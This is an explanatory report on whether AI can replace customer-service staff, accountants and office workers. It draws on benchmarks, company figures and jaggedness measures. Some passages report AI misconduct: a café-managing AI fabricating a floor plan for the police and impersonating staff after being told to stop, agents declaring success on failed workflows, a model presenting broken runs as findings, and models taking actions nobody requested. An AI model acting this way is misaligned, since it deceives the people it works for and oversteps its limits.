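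In May 2025 Klarna began hiring people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that relying on AI had lowered quality, according to FinTech Weekly's *Klarna Reverses Course on AI Customer Support, Resumes Human Hiring*. The details don't fit well with the common view that this proved the AI had failed. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped the recruits, who would work from home when needed, would replace the few thousand human agents Klarna employed through other firms. Customer Experience Dive reported that the AI was still handling two-thirds of inquiries, the same share as in its first month.

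By early 2026, Klarna estimated that its AI assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. In July, Wilson (2026) wrote in *Klarna's AI Customer Service Roadmap* that AI handled routine requests and people handled complex or sensitive ones. Klarna has therefore automated much of its customer service but still employs people to do some of it.

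Starlink, the satellite internet service, uses xAI's voice agent on its phone line. According to xAI figures in The Daily Pac's *xAI Launches grok-voice-think-fast-1.0* (2026), the agent resolves 70% of support calls without a person, and 20% of sales inquiries end in a purchase. xAI later compared a newer model with the old one on live calls and reported significant increases in both rates. xAI had used reinforcement learning to make the newer model talk more like a person, in shorter sentences and with one question at a time. Developers can evidently train some conversational habits directly once they decide to.

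The companies reported all these figures themselves, and some of the callers who never reached a person may have given up. A sale is better evidence, because the customer had to agree to pay.

### Why companies keep people on

Legal responsibility is one reason companies might keep human staff even if AI were as good at the work. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. Although the chatbot's mistake was a failure of skill, the ruling means that a company is responsible for its system's promises much as it is for its staff's, and it cannot discipline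 the system or ask it to explain itself.

The sum was small, but a rare mistake can cost far more than a company saves on an ordinary reply. Suppose the electricity company saves £4 each time AI rather than a clerk answers a letter, and a serious mistake, such as cutting off a customer who depends on medical equipment, costs it £2,000 on average. The saving disappears if the AI makes one more such mistake per 500 letters than the clerks would. The phone-support test has only 114 tasks, far too few to measure an error that rare, so the company can't know even from a score of 99% whether it is safe to go ahead.

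The company can reduce the damage by limiting what the system may do. It might let the AI explain a bill but require a person to approve any refund above £50. The AI then has to pass on every large refund, however well it understands the case, so counting the letters that still need a clerk will understate its ability. Such limits can also be a sensible response to a real weakness, since some models at Sierra's simulated bank took actions nobody had requested.

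Customers may also prefer to talk to a person even when a machine would settle the matter faster, as a woman who has just lost her husband might when she calls about his electricity account. Siemiatkowski said it was critical to be clear with customers that a human will always be available, and Klarna treats human help as a service for its most valued customers. The persuasion experiments provide little evidence about this preference, because the participants did not know whether they were talking to a machine.

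Fewer of these obstacles apply to programming. The electricity company can have AI rewrite its billing program, run the new version on last year's bills, and ask a programmer to look at the differences. If something goes wrong, the company can go back to the old version, but it can't take back a letter it has sent.

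## Replacing the people who use the software

The electricity company also employs people who use its software all day, such as an accountant. Suppose an AI writes her a new accounting program that makes no errors. Entering invoices and producing reports with it is the smaller part of her job. She also decides whether work on a substation is a running cost or an investment, asks an engineer what a £9,000 invoice was for, and warns the finance director that his forecast of next year's costs looks too low. The program stores her decisions and does arithmetic on them. An AI could write it without being able to do the rest of her job.

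An AI might replace an accountant only in operating her software, in which case it just has to be able to use the program. If it stands in for her when the developers test the program, it has to behave as she would, including her mistakes and impatience, so that the developers learn how the program copes with a real user. If it takes over her job, it has to produce accounts that the company is willing to sign.

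### Operating programs through the screen

An AI that wrote an accounting program has little need to operate it through the screen, because it can send the program commands directly. But an accountant also uses the bank's website, the tax authority's forms and a supplier's ordering system, which other organizations built for people with a mouse and keyboard. Researchers call it "computer use" when an AI operates such programs as a person does.

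The best-known test of how well AI can use software is OSWorld, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024). A model receives one of 369 tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting, along with a screenshot of a real desktop. It chooses a click or some keystrokes, receives the next screenshot, and repeats this until it marks the task as finished. A script then checks the result, for instance by reading the saved spreadsheet.

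Computer-science students who had not seen the tasks before completed 72.4% of them, while the best model in April 2024 completed 12.2%. OpenAI's first computer-using agent completed 38.1% in January 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 61.4% that September, and GPT-5.4 passed the students in March 2026 with 75.0%. The later scores come from a corrected version of the test, so the comparison with the students is approximate.

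Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take models much longer than those in the original OSWorld. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%. It is a coincidence that Astra's score almost matches the students' score on the original OSWorld. OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access, and it gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. It reported no human score for this version, so it is unclear whether an office worker would do better or worse.

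Passing the students did not mean that agents could handle every program a job involves. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a test run a month before GPT-5.4 passed the students. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, asked agents to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack and to Epoch's website, a tedious chore that takes him about two hours. Claude clicked on a menu and reported that nothing had opened, although Ho could see that it had. It then copied the text block by block. On another attempt it began reading the article one screenshot at a time, and Ho gave up on it. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor was over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

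Ho also cited a finding that METR's time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for its main software tasks, although both were doubling about twice a year. That gap is between five and seven doublings, which put computer use about three years behind software at the same 50% threshold, even though most office workers can use a computer this way in their first week.

Some kinds of computer use have improved faster since then. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which models play the strategy game Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen. In six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest setting the best model won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Training had given the models a lot of information about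 the game, but the strongest also did reasonably well at its sequel, which came out only this year.

Office work often involves several programs, and a wrong entry in one can cause errors in another. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests agents on workflows that span simulated business applications. An agent passes a workflow only if the final records pass every check. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4%, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a similar test covering eight kinds of work, including personnel and IT support. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 51%.

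How agents fail on these workflows may matter more than how often they fail. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* reports that, in an analysis of earlier models, Claude Opus had declared success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. When an agent reports success, people have no reason to look for a mistake such as a missing invoice, just as they had no reason to look for the obstacles that coding agents left out of their reports.

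### Standing in for users

Before the accountant gets her program, the developers want to watch people use it, but testing with people is slow and expensive. They can have a language model play the user instead, as researchers do in the customer-service tests. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that better assistants made worse simulated users, though one might expect the same models to be best at both.

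Developers train assistants to write complete, orderly replies without mistakes. Real users leave things out, make typing errors, mention a requirement only after the assistant has got it wrong, and stop when they have had enough. An assistant playing a user tends to keep behaving like an assistant, so it states its problem too clearly and is too easy to please. More training as an assistant strengthens these habits.

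Naous and colleagues instead trained models on the users' side of real conversations. When one of these models played the user, GPT-4o solved 57.4% of coding and mathematics problems, compared with 74.6% when an assistant model played the user. GPT-4o was the same in both cases, so tests with the easier user had missed some of its weaknesses.

Later work compared simulated users with real people on customer-service tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and lacked realistic frustration, so service agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that an agent's success rate could vary by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers also overstated agents' performance on moderately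 difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones.

Improving one skill made another worse here, so waiting for better assistants would not have closed the gap. Training a model for the role does close it, and Naous and colleagues managed this with a fairly small model. Until the electricity company's developers have such a model, their simulated accountant will work through a confusing screen that the real accountant would refuse to use.

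### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Copying the article was one of three tasks that Ho took from his own job in February 2026. For the second, he asked Claude Code to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the original's and some features were missing. For the third, he gave Claude Opus 4.5 survey data and asked for an article about it. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, the draft still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again.

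Ho then estimated when AI would have a 50% chance of doing each task well enough for him to use the result. He said late 2027 for the website, mid-2028 for the copying, and late 2028 or early 2029 for the article. He finds writing an article much easier than building the website, but he expected AI to take longer to learn it, because good writing is hard to measure and AI companies can earn more from code.

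Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October. It gave six leading models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. Epoch judged the work by the standards it applies to its staff. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the items on the marking scheme.

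That does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the work, because the items the models met may have been the easier ones, and Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at judgment or at picking up a pattern from examples. For instance, Fable 5.1 saw many graphics in Epoch's style but crammed so much information into its own that the point was hard to find. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart for the same task.

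GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set too low a limit on how much text the models could produce, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra should have raised the limit and rerun the experiment, but it presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Software tests would probably not have caught this, because the program was doing what Astra had set it to do, so someone had to question why so many answers were missing.

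Epoch had also removed the task of making a basic chart from the set, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The average score therefore understates progress, since Epoch can drop a task once AI can do it.

Hong tested six models in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI ability. None of the six met the standard for an employee either. The test is strict in one respect, because the models had to work alone, while a new employee could ask a colleague what a good Epoch chart looks like. It also covers only one small organisation. Still, the same models did the coding and the judging for the same employer, so familiarity with the workplace is unlikely to explain the difference in performance between the two.

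### Why one test gives 16% and another 95%

Results from two larger tests of paid work seem to conflict on how close AI is to replacing people. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients. The best model, Claude Fable 5, produced work at least as good as the freelancer's in 15.8% of them. GDPval, from OpenAI, uses tasks from 44 occupations, and in a recent comparison graders preferred the human expert's work to Fable 5's less than 5% of the time.

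*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares how the tests work. The February scores in the table come from Brand and Burnham, and the later ones come from the Center for AI Safety and from Wiblin.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Where the tasks come from | Real freelance projects | Experts wrote them for the test |
| Typical result | 3D models, video, audio, designs | Documents and spreadsheets |
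| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Graders of the latest scores | People | AI |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% |
| Best score, July 2026 | 15.8% | More than 95% |

A typical GDPval task requires a price quotation for medical equipment, based on the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices. A typical freelance project requires a 3D model of some earbuds and five animations of their features, based only on photographs. AI models are much better with text than with pictures and sound, so the kind of output explains much of the gap.

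The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that models did no worse, and if anything slightly better, on projects that had taken the freelancer longer. The models could not transcribe music, which can be quick for a skilled person, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Time horizons rely on longer tasks being harder, so they are of little use for measuring what models can do in this kind of work.

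Measured success rates can depend heavily on whether people or an AI do the grading. The Center built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people that earlier models succeeded on about 3% of projects overall. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and submit realistic pictures of the result. It submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, misshapen block. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are often bad at operating the software.

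GDPval's latest figure also comes from AI graders, which may rate the models' work more highly than people would. Wiblin points out that, less than a year earlier, AI graders preferred the human work, which makes it hard to attribute the whole rise to their leniency.

Models may also have become familiar with GDPval's public tasks. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with tasks written by experts, runs its own leaderboard with additional private tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the public tasks and 62.9% on Mercor's version, and Grok 4.6 fell from 86.0% to 61.8%. Fable 5 fell less, from 78.6% to 65.3%, moving it from last to first among the five models listed. Harder tasks could explain the lower scores, but would not so easily explain the change in order.

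The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, but the testing conditions improved as well as the models. Brand and Burnham note that the earliest attempts were limited to one hour and had little of the relevant software. By July, models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the money ran out. Some of the rise therefore reflects abilities that models already had. The Center's examples clearly show that the work itself improved, but the Center judged that a client would accept none of its three examples from Fable 5, which included an engagement ring design with crudely rounded prongs.

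Neither test includes much of what the accountant does before she can start. The instructions are complete, the necessary files come with them, and nobody changes their mind halfway through. Brand and Burnham conclude that even if a model scored perfectly, people would delegate more and spend more of their time planning and checking, much as programmers now do. AA-Briefcase, a newer test, has models do a month's work in fields such as product management, starting from thousands of disorderly files. When the test came out in July, Fable 5 met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time.

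### A shop and a café

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has put AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Wiblin described how both were doing in early July.

The café's AI manager, Mona, hired two baristas, whom it supervises through a messaging program. It arranged the electricity and broadband and applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. It orders the food and coffee on most days, but it sometimes misses the deadline, leaving the café with none. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen that can't cook them. It made up the plan of the café that it sent with its application to the police. While trying to get an alcohol licence, it impersonated an employee of Andon Labs. After the company told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

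The café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Under an AI manager called Luna, the San Francisco shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of the rent. Luna handles daily operations fairly well, though it once ordered too many toilet seats and put the extras on sale. It does almost no long-term planning.

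The losses alone don't show that AI is worse at this than people, because most new cafés fail and Andon Labs did not give a human manager the same premises and money. Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine, does have an estimated human score. Each model starts with $500. A year ago the best model finished with about $1,000, and by July the best finished with about $10,000. The test's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. Wiblin says that models rarely step back to work out how to make the most profit, as any sensible person would. Part of the shortfall is also because developers have trained some recent models to avoid the ruthless tactics that work best in the simulation.

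The businesses do show that skill at one part of a job doesn't make up for failure at another. Mona could handle Swedish bureaucracy, which many newcomers to Stockholm would struggle with, but the café still had nothing to sell on the days when Mona forgot to order.

### Why the weakest part decides

Suppose that preparing the electricity company's annual accounts has ten parts, and that the accounts are usable only if all ten are right. An AI gets nine of the parts right 99% of the time. The tenth is deciding which costs are investments, and it gets that right only half the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that the accounts are usable is:

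0.99^9 × 0.50 ≈ 0.46

Making one of the nine strong parts perfect would raise the chance that the accounts are usable by less than half a percentage point, and making all nine perfect would raise it only to 50%. But if the AI learned to make the investment decision correctly three times in four, the accounts would be usable 69% of the time.

Assuming independence makes little difference here. The chance would be 50% if the AI's mistakes in the strong parts always fell in years when it also got the investments wrong, and 41% if no two mistakes fell in the same year.

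This is the simplest explanation for why an AI could write an accounting program without replacing the accountant. Progress in programming mostly improves the parts of her job that software already did well, such as the calculations. The same explanation covers why AI can meet 65% of Epoch's requirements without finishing any task to its standard.

Economists call this an O-ring model, after the seal that failed and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Coey (2026) uses the same model in *On Jaggedness* to argue that AI can be valuable long before its weakest skill catches up, because a company can give each part of a job to whichever does it better, the AI or a person. Suppose the accountant gets every part right 98% of the time. Working alone, she produces usable accounts with probability 0.98^10, or about 82%. If the AI does its nine strong parts and she decides which costs are investments,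 the probability is 0.99^9 × 0.98, or nearly 90%. The combination does better than either alone, even though the AI still can't do the whole job.

Coey considers an AI's worst skill a misleading guide to its effects, because by the time that skill reaches human level, its other skills will be far above that level and companies will have been using them for years.

The part of the job that the AI does badly may be hard to separate from the rest. The £9,000 invoice looks like an ordinary repair until the engineer mentions that his team replaced a transformer. To divide the work, the company needs the AI to identify invoices that might be like this and pass them to the accountant. An agent that reports success when the records are wrong will not pass on enough of them, and if she has to check every invoice herself, the AI saves her little time. Coey accepts that in some jobs, the parts AI does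 well and the parts it does badly are so mixed up that the gains will be limited.

But companies designed today's jobs for people, and they can redesign those jobs. The electricity company could require its engineers to state on each work order whether the job repairs old equipment or replaces it. The AI would no longer have to guess, and the accountant would have fewer questions to ask. Coey expects AI to create strong incentives for such changes, but they take time, and the engineers have to fill in the form correctly.

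Automating one hard part of a job can also reveal another. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast, where the staff prepare questions in advance. If AI wrote better questions than they do, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. People often discover such a part only when everything around it has become easy, so Ho thinks that people who say "this job is just doing Y" will usually predict automation too early.

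That forecast is about AI doing a whole job, but people can lose their jobs without that happening. If the electricity company employed ten accountants and AI took over nine-tenths of each one's work, one person could make the remaining decisions for all ten. The company might find other work for the other nine or let them go, even though its AI couldn't do an accountant's whole job.

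## How uneven current models are and how long the gaps last

How long the accountant keeps making the decisions that AI gets wrong depends on how far AI is behind people at them and how fast it is improving. Both are hard to measure because scores on different tests have no common unit.

### Scores measured against people

Researchers at Google DeepMind want to use people as the common unit. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start with a group of people's average score on a task and the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around that average. They then convert the model's score into a z-score:

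z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the people's average and σ is their standard deviation, so z is the number of standard deviations by which the model beats or trails the average person. The researchers suggest capping z, for example at 3 and −3, so that one vastly superhuman skill doesn't swamp the rest. Their jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores across N tasks, where z̄ is the average of those z-scores:

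J = √( [(z₁ − z̄)² + (z₂ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²] / N )

A model has an index of zero if it beats people by the same margin at everything or trails them by the same margin at everything.

The worked example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles where the solver must work out a rule from a few examples.

| | People's average | Standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
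|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Mathematics z-score | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual reasoning score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| Visual reasoning z-score | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index, J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores. Gemini 3 Pro was better than its predecessor at both tasks, but it improved much more at the puzzles, so J fell.

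Morris and colleagues offer these numbers only to illustrate the method. Two tasks can't show how jagged a model is overall, and the index would change with a different pair. It also depends on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics average comes from strong students who sat the contest, while the puzzle average comes from a more general group. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably hit the cap of 3 in mathematics, and the indices would be about 2.0 and 1.3. Even a model with full marks on both tests would have an index of 0.47, because full marks are 2.5 standard deviations above average in mathematics but only 1.6 in the puzzles. A model that got every question wrong would have an index of 0.52, which is lower than that of either Gemini model.

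The z-scores themselves are more useful for estimating when each ability arrived. If the threshold is the average of each comparison group, Gemini 2.5 Pro had already met it in mathematics, but models didn't meet it in visual reasoning until later. Visual reasoning has improved a lot since Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series. The puzzles are different, so that score can't go in the table, but abstract visual puzzles are no longer a good example of something AI can't do. Other visual work still is, as the freelance design projects showed.

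To apply the index to programming and to explaining bills, somebody would have to give the same bills to many clerks and grade their explanations. Without those grades, researchers mostly compare models with one another.

### Scores that rise together

A model that does well on one test usually does well on others. When Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank models, the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A correlation of 1 would mean two benchmarks put the models in the same order.

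Because of this agreement, Epoch sums up each model in a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which is like rating chess puzzles on the same scale as chess players. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI looks for the capability and difficulty values that best reproduce all the scores it has collected. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability is 130 and GPT-5's is 150.

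One number per model reproduces most of the scores well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for a common factor in another way, by finding the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models. The best sum gave every benchmark a positive weight and explained about half the variation. The next best sum, the "Claudiness" of the title, was only borderline significant. It was higher for models good at working as agents but bad at vision and hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

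Some of this common factor comes from differences in release date. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. A model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at both translation and geometry, so the two scores would correlate even if the skills were unrelated.

Krakauer (2026) reduced this problem in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* by comparing models from the same period. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and code, a single factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It accounted for 64% among four models released after September 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. In people, the equivalent figure is usually 40% to 60%. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a decline. The best models were also close to full marks on some of these tests by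 then, which leaves little variation to analyse. Results depend heavily on which models and tests are used. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three separate factors in language models' scores, while Ilić (2023) found one.

A common factor could exist for either of two reasons, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". A deep factor would be a single underlying ability that governs how well a model does at everything, so developers couldn't improve its coding without also improving its conversation. With a contingent factor, the skills would be separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. But if no developer has worked on a skill, such as explaining bills, we should expect it to improve as an AI gets better at programming only if the factor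 is deep.

Epoch AI counts Claude's pattern as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found in May that the pattern had lasted, with most generations of Claude doing better at software than their general scores implied. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the math scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

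Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the same breakdown for newer models. Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 in software. According to Epoch AI, the best overall score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If software scores have risen at the same pace, Fable's three-point lead there equals about two and a half months of progress. That estimate may be too precise, because Epoch revises the scores as results come in, and by late October Mantell and Stewart reported Fable 5.1's overall score as 166 rather than 164.

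So the best models from rival companies differ by only a few months in any one skill. Each model could still be better at some skills than at others. Epoch's scores for mathematics and software compare models only with other models, so they wouldn't show a weakness that every model shared.

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that models share many of their weaknesses. The researchers had two language models rate about 19,500 test questions for how much they demand of mental abilities such as memory or understanding other people. They then tested three systems from Google and three from OpenAI, and used each system's right and wrong answers to estimate how demanding a question it could handle in each of eight areas.

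The six profiles had nearly the same shape. They were consistently strong in knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak in planning, working out how to use things, and keeping track of objects. The strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly for better planning and better control of several pieces of information at once. It was little better than the others in knowledge or language.

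This is nearly the opposite of an AI that can't talk. But the test questions did not include programming, and three of the six systems were small or old models from OpenAI. The researchers also did not assume that difficulty levels are comparable across areas, so the profiles are better evidence of how similar the systems are than of how language compares with planning. That similarity makes it unlikely that the weaknesses come from one company's choices. The researchers also asked 410 employees which abilities their work requires, and planning ranked among the most important for nearly every activity.

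### Correlated skills can arrive years apart

If all models have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses, their scores on any two skills will correlate strongly, even if they are all much better at one than the other. The invented scores below, for models released one year apart, show why. A score of 100 is a competent person's level at that skill.

| Model released in | Programming | Explaining bills |
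|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 80 | 20 |
| Year 2 | **100** | 40 |
| Year 3 | 120 | 60 |
| Year 4 | 140 | 80 |
| Year 5 | 160 | **100** |

A model's score for explaining bills is always its programming score minus 60, so the correlation between the columns is exactly 1. Yet programming reaches a person's level in year 2, and explaining bills doesn't until year 5. Correlation measures only whether two scores move together, so a constant gap between them doesn't affect it.

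This is why strong correlations between benchmarks are poor evidence that skills will arrive together. They support the weaker claim that a skill which is behind will probably keep improving as the others do. An index built from correlations can also rank models without showing where a person would rank, which is how the two models that topped Epoch's index in November could miss the standard for an employee on every task Hong set them.

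General progress may not make models less jagged. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model to a bridge. The supports are questions it can answer with certainty, and between them it has to guess, with a greater risk of error on longer spans. Suppose the bridge has equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, and any span over 6 metres is unsafe. The average span is 5 metres, which is safe, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on unsafe spans. Doubling the number of supports cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The long spans are still four times as long as the short ones, so the bridge is as uneven as before, but all of it is now safe.

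An AI can be uneven and still do an accountant's job if the gaps in its abilities are small. How long larger gaps keep it from doing the job depends on how fast somebody works to narrow them.

### Turning a gap into months

Converting a gap between two skills into a length of time requires a measure that grows at a known rate in both. Time horizons are the best available because they measure every task by how long it takes a person. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated models' 50% horizons on nine existing benchmarks.

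In software, contest mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast, according to the same study, which is the source of the gap Ho cited. METR repeated the 40-to-100-fold gap in January 2026 without measuring it again, and added that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

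Take a horizon of 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for computer use. To catch up with where software is now, computer use has to go from 2 minutes to 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and then part of the way to 128. That is between five and six doublings. In general:

lag = log₂(h₁ / h₂) × d

Here h₁ is the longer horizon, h₂ is the shorter one, and d is the time the lagging skill's horizon takes to double. A 50-fold gap is about 5.64 doublings, so at four months per doubling the lag is about 23 months. METR also put computer use about two years behind.

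The table gives the lag for other gaps and growth rates. METR reported the first rate, for software, in November 2026. METR (2026) gives a rate of 196 days for software since 2019. The slowest rate is METR's estimate for Tesla's self-driving system.

| Time to double | 40-fold gap | 50-fold gap | 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 19 months | 20 months | 24 months |
| 4 months | 21 months | 23 months | 27 months |
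| 196 days | 34 months | 36 months | 43 months |
| 20 months | 9 years | 9 years | 11 years |

An error in the size of the gap affects the lag much less than an error in the growth rate. If the gap is 100-fold instead of 50-fold, the lag grows by only one doubling time, but if each doubling takes twice as long, the lag doubles. Ho's figures implied a lag of about three years because they had only two doublings a year.

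### When the conversion fails

The formula assumes that both skills keep growing at the same steady rate. Suppose instead that the software horizon doubles every four months and the computer-use horizon every eight. Computer use would then need 45 months to reach software's present horizon, and by that time the software horizon would be 2,500 times as long as it is now. The lag would be longer at each higher threshold.

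Growth can also come in jumps. METR cites OSWorld's finding that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined. If one fault causes most of the failures, fixing it could close several doublings' worth of the gap at once. Clicking can't be the whole explanation, though, because models did about as badly on a test that gave them web pages as text. Voice agents' customer-service scores also rose in a jump, with a single xAI model accounting for most of the increase.

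Some skills might hardly improve at all. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) attribute AI's uneven skills to missing training data. Text records what people did, but seldom how they noticed a mistake or decided to try something else. The researchers asked leading models from late 2025 to build a web page for practising three chess endgames. The models could code a board with movable pieces, which a novice programmer might struggle to do. Their most common failure was including positions that break the rules of chess, though they could have checked the positions with a chess library already in the program.

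If Mineault and colleagues are right, a gap lasts until somebody collects the missing data, and doubling times measured on software tasks can't predict when that will happen. METR had only one domain with short horizons, computer use, and said it did not know whether other such domains would catch up or stagnate.

The estimate for computer use is rough because METR had only each model's overall score on OSWorld and assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does in software. Many of the horizons also lie outside the range of task lengths in the benchmarks. METR expects every benchmark to be easier than real work of the same kind, because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on.

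Time horizons are also of little use for questions about videos, as they were for the freelance projects. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, its success would fall below half only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes, mostly because a video's length has little effect on how hard a question about it is. Explaining a bill may be similar. A clerk might need three minutes to tell a customer why her bill has doubled, whether the reason is an obvious error in the meter reading or something the clerk has to guess from her passing remark about a new car.

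Even where the formula works, it gives the lag for a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept. Mineault and colleagues calculate that since GPT-4, leading models' 80% horizon has stayed at about a fifth of their 50% horizon, even as the 50% horizon grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours. A fivefold gap is 2.3 doublings, so at four months per doubling, models reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about nine months after they reach 50%. The 80% figures are not fully independent of the 50% figures, because METR derives both from the same fitted curve.

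The electricity company would want its bills to be right far more often than that. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks of each length, with errors in well under 1% of them. METR's main software suite had 228 tasks of all lengths for most of 2026, so the formula can't yet give a lag at the reliability the company needs.

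## What forecasters expected to come first, and what did

The target dates of some old AI forecasts have now passed, so we can check whether anyone foresaw the order in which AI would gain its skills. Long before language models existed, writers on AI took seriously the idea of an AI that could program brilliantly but could not hold a conversation.

### Programming before talking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, gave a reason why AI might learn to program well before it could do easier tasks in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2007). People have a large visual cortex, so they see at a glance that a chair is in their way. They have nothing similar for code and must reason through it slowly and abstractly. Yudkowsky suggested giving an AI a sense for code, so that it could perceive a program's structure as directly as people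 perceive a chair. Such an AI might program better than people while its general intelligence was still fairly primitive. Its sense for code would not help it talk to users, for example to explain an electricity bill.

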